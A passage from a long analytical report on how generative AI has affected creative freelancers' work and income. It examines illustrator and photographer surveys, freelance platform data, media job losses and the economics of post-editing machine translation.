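Other British surveys give lower figures. About a quarter of illustrators in the Society of Authors' survey had lost work by early 2024, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. In a survey of 689 British comics creators, covered in The Daily Cartoonist's *Cartooning International*, 36% "believe or know" that they have lost work or income to generative AI. Creators often can't be certain, because clients who stop calling rarely explain why.

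The Beijing News's *AI冲击插画行业* (2026) ("AI hits the illustration trade") gives the most detailed account of the AOI's figures on lost income. Among illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate what it would have paid, over half put the loss at £2,500 or more in the previous 12 months, 40% at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. The median estimate was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000.

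CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, found that British artists whose main occupation is visual art had a median self-employed income of £12,500. The median loss in the AOI survey is 20 to 40% of that, although illustrators who lost a lot may also have earned more to begin with.

The 2025 and 2026 figures do not show that losses shrank between the two years. The 2025 figure, from Isabelle Doran's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*, is an average loss of £9,262 among illustrators who had lost work. It looks higher than the 2026 figure, but an average can be far above the median when a few people lose a great deal. Most of the group in the 2026 survey had lost less than £5,000, but if the top quarter lost £25,000 each on average, the average for the whole group would be around £8,000.

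The 46% amounts to about 250 illustrators, some of whom could not estimate their losses. At most about 60 illustrators, or 11% of all respondents, could have reported losing £10,000 or more.

More than half of the respondents said their income from illustration had fallen over the year, whatever the cause. The AOI warns against blaming AI for the whole decline, because the economy is weak and clients have been cutting creative budgets for years. CREATe found that visual artists' median self-employed income had already fallen by 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023.

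The decline may also be uneven. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) covers a survey in which median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in Britain and the United States but falling for part-timers. More illustrators were also taking jobs outside the field. Established full-timers may have kept their clients while part-timers lost occasional small commissions. But the same pattern would appear if the lowest-paid full-timers took other jobs and became part-timers, which would raise the full-time median without anyone earning more.

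### Briefs, fees and deadlines

Illustrators who keep their clients may still find that the work has changed. Among the AOI's respondents, 62% had received AI-generated images in a brief or a moodboard (a collection of reference pictures showing the look a client wants). Clients had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw an AI image. Respondents also reported pressure to accept lower fees (31%) and requests for shorter deadlines (27%).

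These changes are probably connected. Usually, a client describes what a picture is for, and the illustrator proposes ideas and sketches before drawing the final version. A client who arrives with a finished-looking AI image may feel that the ideas are already settled and only the drawing is left to pay for. In the pay experiments by Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, participants cut workers' pay partly because they thought the workers had contributed less of the central idea, and a client who brings an AI image has some grounds for thinking the same of the illustrator.

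Whether the illustrator is worse off depends on how much time the AI image saves. Suppose an illustration pays £400 and takes ten hours, or £40 an hour. If the client supplies an AI image and cuts the fee to £300, the illustrator has to finish in seven and a half hours to earn the same hourly rate. That may be possible if the client accepts a fresh drawing based on the image. It is less likely if the client wants to keep details that make no sense, such as a staircase that leads into a wall, but also wants the illustrator to correct them.

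Corrêa de Brito notes that comics artists in the survey had lost jobs to AI and had also taken jobs redrawing or refining its output. Some of this work is AI cleanup, which means repairing images that clients first made with AI.

In the AOI's survey, 60% of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. For the overall figure to be 46%, about 42% of respondents must have placed themselves in a marginalised group. If the true proportion among illustrators were only 25%, the overall figure would fall to 42%, so it doesn't depend much on how many marginalised illustrators responded. The reason for the gap between the groups is less clear. Marginalised illustrators may have fewer established clients, or they may do more of the low-budget work that AI replaces most easily.

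### How the AOI invited people to answer

The invitation to the Association of Illustrators' survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, is public, which is unusual for a survey of this kind and makes it possible to judge who was likely to respond. Its opening paragraph lists harms that some illustrators were already seeing, including lower fees, shorter deadlines, AI images in the commissioning process and imitation of their style. The association then explains that it will use the answers in reports, campaigning and talks with the government.

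That gives illustrators who have lost work more reason to answer than those who haven't. The AOI did try to reach both groups, telling readers that their experience mattered whether AI had affected them "directly, indirectly, or not at all". It also asked them to pass the survey on to other illustrators, agents, teachers and graduates, so nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, and nobody can calculate a response rate.

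A plausible difference in response rates could have inflated the survey's result. The survey would show 46% even if only 32% of illustrators had lost work to AI, provided that those affected were 1.8 times as likely to answer as everyone else.

Sampling bias less easily explains the rise since 2025. The AOI's earlier respondents presumably also included too many illustrators with losses, so the bias would have to have grown considerably to account for the whole increase. This could have happened. The AOI's 2026 report also draws on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people, and if the 32% figure came from that survey, the 549 people who answered in 2026 may have been a more worried group. Still, an increase would be expected after ChatGPT's image tools improved in March 2025, so the rise itself is more believable than its exact size of 14 points.

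The invitation could also have affected the answers, because illustrators read about reduced fees and shorter deadlines just before reporting whether they had experienced them. Such a reminder helps people recall real events, but it also encourages them to connect an ordinary fee dispute with AI.

### Photographers

The Association of Photographers (AOP), a British professional body with about 3,000 members, ran a survey in January 2026. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that 58% of respondents had lost commissioned work to generative AI, the same share as in 2025. The average reported loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900. But respondents' income also rose by 10% over the same year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026).

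These averages are unlikely to describe a typical photographer. A photographer who earned £50,000 in the first year and £55,000 in the second, and whose losses to AI matched the averages, would have earned £64,400 and then £89,900 without AI. Some photographers' earnings do rise by 40% in a year, but those of a whole profession don't.

More probably, the income and loss figures describe different people. PetaPixel prints the total loss as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", but the dollar amount shows that it should be £1.012 million. Dividing that by the average loss of £34,900 gives 29 people. About 600 members took part, so it seems that only a small fraction of them put a figure on their loss, and the average covers only those members. The others could easily have had a good enough year to raise average income by 10%.

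With 29 people, a few large losses can raise the average a lot. If 24 of them had each lost £14,400, the previous year's average, the other five would have had to lose about £133,000 each for the average to reach £34,900. The median loss would still be £14,400. The AOP quotes one member who put their own loss at between £50,000 and £100,000, so losses on roughly this scale occur. In London Freelance's *For the future of humanity*, Doran, the AOP's chief executive, says that most members work in advertising, design and editorial. Some now have to pitch for a job against an AI proposal. A photographer who loses one advertising campaign can lose far more money than an illustrator who loses a magazine commission.

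The higher average may mean that photographers have begun losing bigger jobs to AI. It could equally mean that a slightly different small group of photographers answered the question in 2026. Publishing the median and the number of people who answered would largely settle which explanation is right.

The AOP's figures for photographs have a related problem:

| AOP members' reports | 2025 | 2026 | Change per person | Change as published |
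|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost commissions to AI | 58% | 58% | None | None |
| Average loss | £14,400 | £34,900 | +142% | +142% |
| Commissioned images licensed, per person | 10,500 | 4,800 | −54% | −65% |
| Images visible on own websites, per person | 14,000 | 9,000 | −36% | −46% |

The last two rows differ because the published changes seem to compare totals instead of averages. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* gives totals of roughly 1.8 million licensed images in 2025 and 628,000 in 2026, a 65% fall. But dividing each total by the average per person implies that about 170 photographers answered the question in 2025 and 130 in 2026, so part of the fall reflects fewer responses.

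Even the 54% needs some caution. An average of 10,500 commissioned images licensed a year is almost 30 a day, so the sample must include photographers who license pictures in bulk. If one of them stopped answering the survey, the average could fall sharply without any photographer losing a job.

PhotoWorkout also reports a total loss of £104.7 million across the membership of the Association of Photographers (AOP). This is £34,900 multiplied by 3,000, so it is correct only if members lost as much on average as the photographers who gave a figure. But according to the AOP's press release *Brave New World?* (2026), 42% of respondents had lost no commissions to AI, and the 3,000 members include students, assistants and agents. The release also says that "income is down by 142%", but income cannot fall by more than 100%, and the figure is the increase in the average loss.

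The 58% is on firmer ground, since it comes from a simple question that many more members could answer. But an earlier survey casts some doubt on it too. In September 2024, only 30% of AOP respondents had lost work to AI. By February 2025 the figure was 58%, according to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*. (Doran describes the change as an increase of 21%, which doesn't match either figure.)

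AI is unlikely to have taken work from another quarter of photographers in five months, before the big improvement in ChatGPT's images in March 2025. But the politics changed in those months. In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. The AOP held a town hall in January and gave its members template letters to send to their MPs. Photographers who answered a survey during that campaign were probably more likely to have a grievance than those who answered in September, and more likely to suspect AI when a commission fell through.

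### What "Brave New World?" adds

The AOI, the AOP, the Society of Authors, the performers' union Equity and the Independent Society of Musicians published *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of Generative AI* on 29 January 2026. (The ALCS report with almost the same name is a separate publication.) Together the five organisations represent over 80,000 people. Their surveys covered 10,000 people, according to Digital Camera World.

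The report shouldn't count as separate confirmation that 58% of photographers have lost work, because it draws on surveys the organisations had already carried out. Its figure of nearly a third for illustrators, which The Independent quotes, matches the AOI's 32% from 2025. Combining several self-selected surveys increases the number of responses, but the same kinds of people are still missing.

Its case studies are more useful because they suggest how a loss might happen. Tim Flach, the AOP's president, typed "Tim Flach Tiger Image" into an image generator and got a picture resembling his own animal photographs. A client who wants that look could now get something like it without hiring him, and he would never hear about the job. The example doesn't show that any client has done this, but it explains why photographers can't count all their losses. Few clients would type in an unknown photographer's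 name, so beginners are more likely to lose work to generic images than to copies of their own style. The organisations worry about beginners too, and expect AI to reduce the number of entry-level and mid-level jobs.

The AOP forecasts in the report that, without regulation, generative AI could "hollow out" Britain's £2.4 billion photography industry within five years. The survey can't support this. If all of the roughly 50,000 professional photographers in Britain had lost £34,900, the total would be about £1.75 billion in a single year, nearly three quarters of the industry's value, and a loss that large would be obvious without a survey.

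Doran is open about why the organisations produced the report. The government had agreed to assess the economic impact of its copyright plans, and they doubted that it would give a fair picture of what was happening to creators. This is reasonable for a professional body, and it doesn't mean the losses were invented. But the same organisations collected the evidence, chose which figures to publish and used them to argue for a change in the law.

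### Lower figures from Japan

The Freelance League of Japan surveyed nearly 25,000 creators in 2025, and about 12% reported losing income because of AI. That is just over a quarter of the British figure for illustrators in 2026.

Some of the gap arises because the two organisations counted different things. An illustrator who lost one job to AI but found another and ended the year with the same income would be included in the AOI's 46%, but not necessarily in the Japanese figure. The share of AOI respondents who lost a substantial sum is a closer match. Over half of those who could give a figure had lost £2,500 or more, which is at most about a quarter of all respondents. The Japanese survey also took place a year earlier, when the AOI's figure was 32%.

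These adjustments reduce the difference but don't eliminate it. The Japanese survey may be unrepresentative despite its size, but there is no obvious reason why self-selection would have made its 12% figure too low. If anything, the Japanese result suggests that British surveys overstate how many artists have suffered a serious loss.

Surveys also differ in whom they count as artists. A study published in 2026 surveyed 378 visual artists, accepting anyone who identified as a professional visual artist or had ever earned money from visual art. This included videographers and tattoo artists as well as illustrators and graphic designers. A tattooist's client can get a design from a chatbot but still needs someone to apply it. Results for such a broad group help show how artists regard AI at work, but they can't be compared with the AOI's 46% as an estimate of lost commissions.

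### Uploads to Pixiv

Surveys depend on what artists remember and choose to report. Kim, Jin and Lee instead studied activity on Pixiv, a Japanese website where artists post illustrations and comics and viewers bookmark their favorites. After an AI image generator launched, illustrators uploaded less and their work attracted fewer bookmarks. These declines were larger for subjects with more AI images.

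Competition for viewers would explain this pattern. Someone searching for pictures of a popular game character will look at only a limited number. If AI users have posted hundreds of new ones, a hand-drawn picture is less likely to be seen and bookmarked, and its artist has less reason to draw that character again. Artists who draw subjects that AI users ignore don't face this added competition. The difference between subjects is valuable evidence because a general decline in Pixiv's popularity would have affected all of them.

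Artists might also have uploaded less because they didn't want AI companies to train on their work. The AOP says this is the most likely reason its members now show fewer photographs on their websites. On Pixiv, fear of training could also explain some of the difference between subjects, if artists became most worried where they saw the most AI images.

The study is good evidence that AI images crowd out human ones where the two compete for attention, but it doesn't estimate how much illustrators lost in fees. Uploads are a poor measure of paid work because many people post on Pixiv for pleasure, and a professional may upload less because she is busy with clients. Bookmarks are closer to income, since a popular portfolio helps an illustrator find work, but they don't turn into commissions at a fixed rate.

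### Artists' hours and designers' jobs in the United States

In *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, the economist Christos Makridis summarises his study of US artists, which found clearer changes in hours than in pay. He thinks creative work may be becoming "more iterative", with more versions of each piece. AI could therefore increase the time artists spend working before their pay adjusts.

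This is plausible for anyone who works with clients. When a designer could offer three sketches, the client picked one. If AI makes it easy to produce 20, the client may want to see them all and then ask for a combination of two. An artist who used to earn $1,000 for a 40-hour week and now works 44 hours for the same money has lost 9% of her hourly pay, even though her annual income hasn't changed.

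In an article for the polling company Gallup, Makridis concludes that early data "do not show a collapse in artistic work". The British surveys are consistent with this, since nearly half of illustrators could have lost at least one job without total employment falling much.

There is no equivalent of the AOI survey for designers. On freelance platforms, demand for image work fell after the first image generators appeared, but design's share of Upwork posts has recently been almost steady. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) compared two sets of US job advertisements from six months apart and found that the number for creative professionals had risen and that more of them asked for AI skills. It describes the change as redistribution rather than replacement.

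Adobe sells both design software and AI image tools, so it has a strong interest in this conclusion. The comparison is also weak because hiring varies by season, and two sets of job advertisements six months apart can't distinguish a seasonal rise from a lasting one. A fair test would compare the same months across several years, starting before 2022.

Job advertisements also mostly concern salaried posts, and a company may hire a designer to replace freelancers. If one employee with AI tools can produce the banners and brochures that used to go to five freelancers, Adobe's data would include the advertisement for that job but not the freelancers' lost commissions.

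## How much of the loss was caused by AI?

Generative AI probably caused most of the early fall in demand for writing on freelance platforms. The usual method puts ChatGPT's share of the fall at about two thirds on the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, but the share could be below half or above 80%, depending on the comparison group. Older machine translation caused part of the decline in translation work, and its effect is hard to separate from that of generative AI. The evidence that AI caused the losses is weaker for design and illustration, and weakest for the widely quoted loss of 200,000 American media jobs, many of them in film.

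The two-thirds estimate comes from comparing the fall in writing posts with the fall in posts for data entry, audio and video. For every 100 writing posts before ChatGPT, there were about 61 afterwards, a loss of 39. Posts in the comparison group fell by about 12%, so other causes alone would have left about 88 writing posts. ChatGPT would then account for the other 27 lost posts, or 69% of the loss. If only data entry is used as the comparison, ChatGPT's share is 45%, which is probably too low because ChatGPT can do data entry too. If only video is used, the share is 82%.

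On the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied, posts for substitutable work fell by about 11%, while comparison posts grew by 17%. If demand for substitutable work would also have grown without AI, then AI reduced it by more than the recorded fall.

Freelancers themselves blame AI less often. Critical Playground's *The Cultural Economy Under Pressure* cites a Creative UK survey in which 66% of creative freelancers had less work than in 2020, and just over a fifth said generative AI had reduced demand for their services. So at most about a third of those with less work blamed AI. But the survey covered many creative trades, some of which AI barely affects, and freelancers often don't know why a client has stopped giving them work.

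### The pandemic boom and tighter budgets

During the pandemic, businesses moved online and hired freelancers to fill their websites. If the recent losses were only the end of that boom, demand should have started falling as offices reopened, fallen most in the work that had grown most, and then levelled off. But content writing's share of Upwork posts was still falling in 2026. The end of the boom also doesn't explain why job posts in the submarkets that Liu, Xu and colleagues tracked dropped by about 10% as soon as ChatGPT appeared.

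The data in the four early platform studies start in 2021 or 2022, so they don't show demand before the pandemic. If demand for writing grew faster than demand for video in 2020, it could also have fallen further as the pandemic boom ended. Comparing the two would then wrongly attribute the extra fall to ChatGPT.

The losses don't fit the pattern expected from higher interest rates. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, which gave firms a reason to cut marketing. They would probably have cut expensive items first and started buying again once rates came down. Instead, demand fell most for the cheapest text. Job posts for "About Us" pages fell by more than half in 2023, while posts for explainer video scripts, often paid for from the same marketing budget, did not fall significantly. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, but content writing still lost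 almost a third of its share of Upwork job posts between early 2025 and early 2026.

Interest rates are a more serious rival explanation for the fall in design work. They began rising within weeks of DALL-E 2's announcement, so either higher rates or AI could have reduced demand during 2022. Comparing design with data entry, audio and video removes the effect of interest rates only if firms were equally willing to cut spending on all four.

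Tight budgets and AI can also cause the same job loss. eMarketer's *Advertising lost 800 jobs in September amid industry upheaval* reports that agencies were seeking savings because of tariffs and economic uncertainty, while many brands were moving from agencies to automation. If an agency replaces a copywriter with ChatGPT because its budget has shrunk, both causes are necessary, and no statistical method can assign each a share of the loss.

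### Fees and competition

A change in platform fees affects every trade on the platform, so comparing trades removes most of its effect. The remaining effect depends on job size. A fixed charge of $5 per contract adds 10% to the cost of a $50 job but 1% to a $500 one, so it would reduce demand more for short writing jobs than for long programming contracts. But it would reduce demand for short editing jobs just as much, and demand for editing held up in Teutloff and colleagues' data.

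Upwork's main fee change in 2023 should have helped small jobs, since in May it replaced a commission that started at 20% on the first $500 from each client with a flat 10%. Even so, Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was clearly reducing clients' activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. This fits Teutloff and colleagues' finding that short jobs disappeared first. Upwork would presumably rather blame AI than its own prices, but it also had good reason not to tell investors that AI was taking its business.

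More competition among freelancers would lower prices and leave each person with less work, but it wouldn't reduce the number of job posts. Lower prices might even lead clients to post more. In the submarkets that Liu, Xu and colleagues studied, bids fell less than job posts did, so freelancers faced more competition for each job because there were fewer jobs, not because newcomers were arriving. Competition from newcomers explains more of the pressure on pay in software, where many did arrive, perhaps with AI's help.

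### Machine translation before ChatGPT

Frey and Llanos-Paredes trace the effect of machine translation on American translators' jobs back to 2010. European freelancers' answers suggest that this older technology doesn't explain the whole loss. If it did, demand would have declined steadily through 2022, and ChatGPT's release would have made little difference. But in early 2022, after five years of neural machine translation, far more of these freelancers expected growth than decline. Two years later, they reported an overall fall in work.

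The older trend could still account for part of the loss that platform studies attribute to ChatGPT. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, the midpoints of the periods before and after ChatGPT's release are about 16 months apart. If translation posts had already been falling by 6% a year relative to other work, that trend alone would have reduced them by about 8% over that time. ChatGPT would then have caused a 16% fall in posts for Western European languages, instead of the published 23%.

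The steeper fall for Western European languages doesn't help to separate the two causes, because older systems handled those languages well too.

The rapid spread of machine translation after 2022 also has at least two possible explanations. Agencies may have adopted it because language models translated better than older systems. Or ChatGPT may have made clients comfortable with machine output that had been good enough for years. In that case, translators lost work because of generative AI even where an older system did the translating.

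### Do the platform comparisons hold up?

All the platform estimates assume that exposed and comparison work would have followed the same trend without AI. If the two groups were already drifting apart by half a percent a month, that would be hard to see in the noisy data from before ChatGPT. Over the period Demirci and colleagues studied, a drift of that size would produce a relative fall of about 6%, much less than the 30% they found for writing. To explain the full 30%, the groups would have had to drift apart more than five times as fast, which would probably have been obvious before ChatGPT's release.

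The timing also suggests that AI played a role. Hui and colleagues found losses among designers after image generators appeared, and among writers after ChatGPT appeared several months later. A single downturn doesn't easily explain both sets of losses.

Studies that compare individual freelancers can understate the loss of work when writers change trades. Suppose 1,000 writers share 1,000 writing jobs a month, and 1,000 video editors share 1,000 video jobs. Writing jobs then fall to 700, and 100 writers become video editors. The remaining 900 writers get 0.78 jobs each, a fall of 22%. The 1,100 video editors get 0.91 jobs each, a fall of 9%. Relative to video editors, writers seem to have lost only 14% of their work, less than half of the 30% fall in writing jobs.

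Some freelancers, especially copywriters and translators, did move in this way. Studies that count job posts mostly avoid the problem because clients decide how many jobs to post.

Job-post studies have a different weakness. Posts can stop while the work continues, because a client who likes a writer can start paying her directly to avoid the platform's fees. This could explain the relative fall in writing posts only if writers' clients began leaving the platforms faster than video editors' clients around the time of ChatGPT's release. The work should then have turned up outside the platforms, but in surveys there, translators, illustrators and novelists who write copy all reported losses.

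### Did firms that cut freelance spending buy AI?

Client firms' payments offer the most direct test of whether AI replaced freelancers. Stevens, whose employer Ramp processes such payments, sorted firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance platforms in the second quarter of 2022, then compared how the groups' spending changed.

By the third quarter of 2025, the firms that had relied most on platforms had cut that share by 15 percentage points more than those that had relied on them least. They had also increased the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic by 0.8 points more, and they had started buying AI earlier. Stevens concludes that they replaced each dollar of freelance work with 3 cents of AI. (Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about 5 cents, which also fits better with his estimate that AI was 20 to 25 times cheaper.)

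The end of a hiring boom would explain why heavy users of freelancers cut back, but not why they went on to buy more AI than other firms. But these firms may have been young technology companies that hire freelancers while they are small and buy access to AI models to build products. In the whole sample, AI's share of spending in late 2025 was more than four times the share that went to freelance platforms in late 2021, so most of the AI spending must have paid for something other than replacing platform freelancers.

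The 3 cents may not measure a saving. Suppose a firm paid freelancers $10,000 for a website in spring 2022, finished the site, and later spent $300 on chatbot subscriptions because its competitors had them. In the data, this firm would seem to have replaced each dollar of freelance work with 3 cents of AI, although it stopped paying freelancers because the site was finished.

The top group probably contains many firms like this, because Stevens selected it for heavy spending in a single quarter. He acknowledges that its members had spent significantly more in late 2021 than in early 2022, so their decline began before ChatGPT. He points out that the later drop was much larger and lasted longer, but firms that had finished their projects would also cause a large and lasting drop.

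Among firms that had relied on platforms somewhat less, the rate was ten times as high, at 30 cents per dollar, but the result was statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens thinks the true rate is between the two. Neither rate includes the time employees spend writing prompts and checking the output.

Stevens counts only payments to the platforms, but Ramp also handles invoices, so its records might show whether firms that left Upwork began paying freelancers directly. Separating payments for writing from those for programming would also make the test much more useful.

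### Is creative work moving instead of shrinking?

Adobe's June 2026 study concludes that AI is redistributing creative work, based partly on an 8% rise in US job postings for creative professionals between September 2025 and April 2026. The rise was only about 800 postings, and a change in data source could easily account for it. Adobe took the September count from the job sites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, but took the April count from the data company Revelio Labs after Indeed changed its policy.

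Adobe's figures also suggest a decline in postings from small businesses, the employers most likely to use freelancers. Medium-sized and large companies' share of the postings rose from 64% to 69%, so the number from small businesses must have fallen by about 7%. The same caution about sources applies here. Adobe also has direct evidence of replacement, which is more relevant to freelancers. Several creatives said they were doing less social media work because some clients now generated it themselves.

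*In-Demand Skills 2026*, by three Upwork employees (Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu, 2026), states that image and video generators "have not decreased demand for video editing, image editing, or illustration skills". It compares freelancers' earnings from US clients in 2025 with those in 2024, so it leaves out any fall in 2022 and 2023, just after the image generators appeared. It doesn't give a figure for illustration.

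Changes in how clients describe jobs could also hide a loss. Earnings from "AI image generation and editing" rose by 95%, and some of those clients would once have hired an illustrator.

More recent figures make the claim harder to believe. According to 虎嗅网, the total number of posts on Upwork fell by 19.1% in the first half of 2026. Chin and colleagues give each kind of work's share of posts in the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Combining the two shows roughly how the number of posts changed, assuming that the 19.1% is also a comparison with the first half of 2025:

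| Kind of work | Share of Upwork posts, early 2025 | Early 2026 | Implied change in number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −44% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −28% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −20% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | −6% |

These rough estimates come from two sources and count posts, whereas Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu measured earnings in an earlier period. Still, they suggest that demand for illustration was falling by 2026, and that the number of video posts fell even though video's share rose.

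The general decline on Upwork could come from a weak economy or from clients using AI for many kinds of work, so it doesn't show how much of the loss AI caused. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* calls AI substitution "real, but limited and transitional", but the company's later statement to investors about small contracts suggests that the effect is still considerable.

Finding a comparison group that AI hasn't affected has also become harder. Clients can now use AI for a good deal of IT work, so IT no longer shows what would have happened without AI. Figures from the data company Vollna, which 虎嗅网 cites, show that job posts fell in 11 of Upwork's 12 main categories in 2025, including by 32% in writing, 20% in translation, and 27% in IT and networking. Relative to IT, writing posts fell by only 7% and translation posts rose by 10%, but that doesn't mean AI helped translators.

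### Employment studies in Denmark and the United States

Studies of employees find smaller effects. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report effects of less than 1% in Denmark. In the United States, they report that companies adopting AI reduced their hiring of junior employees aged 22 to 25 by 13%. (Teutloff is also one of the review's authors, so its summary of the platform evidence is not fully independent of his own study.)

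The Danish result does not rule out large losses among freelancers. If one worker in 50 were a writer, translator or illustrator and all of them lost 30% of their work, average employment would fall by only 0.6%. A company that needs less text can also give its staff other duties, but it has no reason to keep hiring freelancers.

Employees may lose pay instead of jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) uses records of what people do with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023, and no detectable effect on employment. It estimates the lost income at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. A loss that large suggests that wages were about 6.7% lower than they would otherwise have been, which is more than a slight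 slowdown in growth.

This resembles freelancers' reports of falling rates, but AI may not be the cause. People use chatbots most for office work, yet the decline was 24.3% for service workers and not significant for top earners. Low-paid American workers received unusually large raises during the labour shortage of 2021 and 2022, and the end of those raises could produce the same pattern. Edlich and Slok work for the investment firm Apollo. If their study relies on official wage data, which leave out the self-employed, it is of little help on freelancers' pay.

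### The 200,000 lost media jobs

Politano's *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026) counted more than 200,000 jobs lost in American creative industries over four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Nearly half of the losses were in film and sound recording, and more than 70,000 were in written publishing. Broadcasting, streaming and graphic design also lost jobs.

The scale of the loss is fairly certain. Gioino (2026), in *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*, counted 189,000 lost jobs: 120,000 in film and sound recording, 29,000 in broadcasting and streaming, and 40,000 in publishing. Florida, an urbanist, told Gioino he wasn't sure that Politano's numbers were right, but Politano's count is close to Gioino's.

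The cause is much less certain. Employment in film and television production peaked in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so any count that starts then will show a large loss since ChatGPT. Strikes by writers and actors stopped much of the industry's work in 2023. Axios (2026) also points to the end of the streaming boom, mergers, and production moving out of the United States. In Los Angeles, filming days fell by 46% between 2022 and 2025. AI video tools were too limited for most of that period to have caused much of the drop.

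Politano's main argument for AI's influence is that all the digital arts are losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. Performing arts and spectator sports gained about 67,000 jobs over the same four years. This argument uses live entertainment as an informal control group, but live venues were still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, while film employment was at its peak. Employment in the two would probably have diverged even without AI.

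Politano says that AI's share of the losses is extremely difficult to prove, partly because media companies conceal their use of AI to avoid a public backlash and protect their copyrights. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reported the same count but was much more confident that AI was the cause.

The figures also provide little information about freelance translators, writers and illustrators. Payroll counts leave out the self-employed, so the total would not change if a magazine replaced all of its freelance illustrators with an image generator. The industries in Politano's count also don't include translation agencies.

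Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from similar data. California lost about 114,000 creative jobs between late 2022 and 2025, and the college says AI was not responsible. It attributes half of the loss to national trends in creative industries and half to conditions in California, such as high costs. It shows that California's underperformance was no worse in industries more exposed to AI. But companies across the country can use AI, so most of AI's effect would be in the national half, which this test does not cover.

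The college's occupational evidence is stronger. Employment grew in the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI, including among writers and artists. But that quarter also includes software developers, and a writer who has lost half their orders still counts as employed in the household survey behind these figures. The college also interviewed more than 20 people, mostly in film, animation and software, and concluded that AI was replacing "tasks, not workers". One interviewee, a video editor, no longer had the budget for an assistant and had been told about AI tools instead.

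## How did translation turn into correcting machine output, and what does that pay?

Post-editing was spreading among translators years before ChatGPT, largely because agencies asked for it. In China it now makes up about 40% of translation tasks, and software completes nearly 30% without human work. Agencies pay less per word for post-editing because they expect it to take less time. In the largest study of speed, it was 66% faster than translation on average, so a discount of about 40% would leave hourly earnings unchanged. Some translators report cuts of 50 to 70%, and only unusually fast post-editors could earn as much per hour at those rates.

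### From machine draft to delivery

A post-editing job starts when an agency loads the client's text into a translation program, which splits it into segments, usually single sentences. For each segment, the program searches a store of earlier translations, called a translation memory, and reuses any match. A machine translation system drafts the segments without a match.

Some agencies then use quality estimation, in which software predicts how good each draft is without a correct translation to compare it with. An agency might deliver every sentence that scores above 95 out of 100 unedited and send the rest to a post-editor. Lowering the threshold to 85 would save money on checking, but more errors would reach the client.

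Software that marks errors in machine translations can miss serious ones. In *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) planted 16 critical errors, such as a wrong negation or a serious omission, in Dutch machine translations for an experiment with professional translators. xCOMET, a quality estimation system, marked only 11.

The post-editor sees the original and the draft side by side, compares them and corrects the draft. In this invented example, the draft reads well but is wrong in two places:

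| Text | Sentence |
|---|---|
| English original | The virtual ward is open to patients who do not need a hospital bed. |
| Machine draft | La sala virtual está abierta a pacientes que necesitan una cama de hospital. |
| Corrected translation | La unidad de hospitalización virtual está abierta a pacientes que no necesitan una cama de hospital. |

For *APEX-VW* (Escribe, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026), professionals post-edited Spanish machine translations of documents from Britain's National Health Service. One document used the term "virtual ward", a service that looks after patients at home instead of in hospital, 35 times. The draft mostly translated it as "sala virtual", which means a virtual room and which a Spanish reader might take for an online meeting, so the post-editor had to make the same correction again and again. Another document mentioned virtual wards 254 times, and the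 draft switched between several translations, so the post-editor also had to make them consistent.

The missing "no" is more dangerous because the draft is good Spanish but means the opposite of the original. Someone who reads only the Spanish can't know that, so post-editors have to compare the two texts.

After the post-editor finishes, some agencies have a second linguist revise the translation. A project manager then checks that it meets the client's specifications and delivers it.

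### What ISO 18587 requires

ISO 18587, the main international standard for this work, defines full post-editing as correction that produces a text comparable to a human translation (International Organization for Standardization, 2017). Light post-editing aims only for a text that readers can understand. In the example above, a light post-editor would still have to restore the missing "no" but might leave "sala virtual" if readers could work out what it meant.

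The requirements of ISO 18587 cover only full post-editing. CertBetter's *ISO 18587 A Beginner Guide to Post-Editing of Machine Translation Output* summarises them. Before the work starts, the agency must check that the text is suitable for machine translation. The post-editor must correct the language, make sure the translation adds and omits nothing, and follow the client's glossary and style guide. Afterwards the agency verifies the result, and post-editors can report recurring errors so developers can improve the system.

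The standard requires post-editors to have the same qualifications as translators: a degree in translation or linguistics, a degree in another subject plus two years of full-time experience, or five years of experience without a relevant degree.

ISO 18587 is less strict about who checks the work. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, points out that the equivalent standard for human translation treats revision by another person as a key step, while ISO 18587 treats it as key for human translation but not for post-editing, although both should reach the same quality. The post-editor may therefore be the last person to compare the translation with the original, and may earn less per word than a translator whose work a colleague would revise.

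ISO 18587, the post-editing standard, is being revised. Crossley's *ISO 18587*, written for the Association of Translation Companies, says the new version will put more weight on what the client wants, including the level of post-editing, and will help project managers decide whether a text is suitable for post-editing. The group revising the standard hoped to publish it in October 2026, but the German standards body DIN (2026) was still accepting comments on the draft until 11 November.

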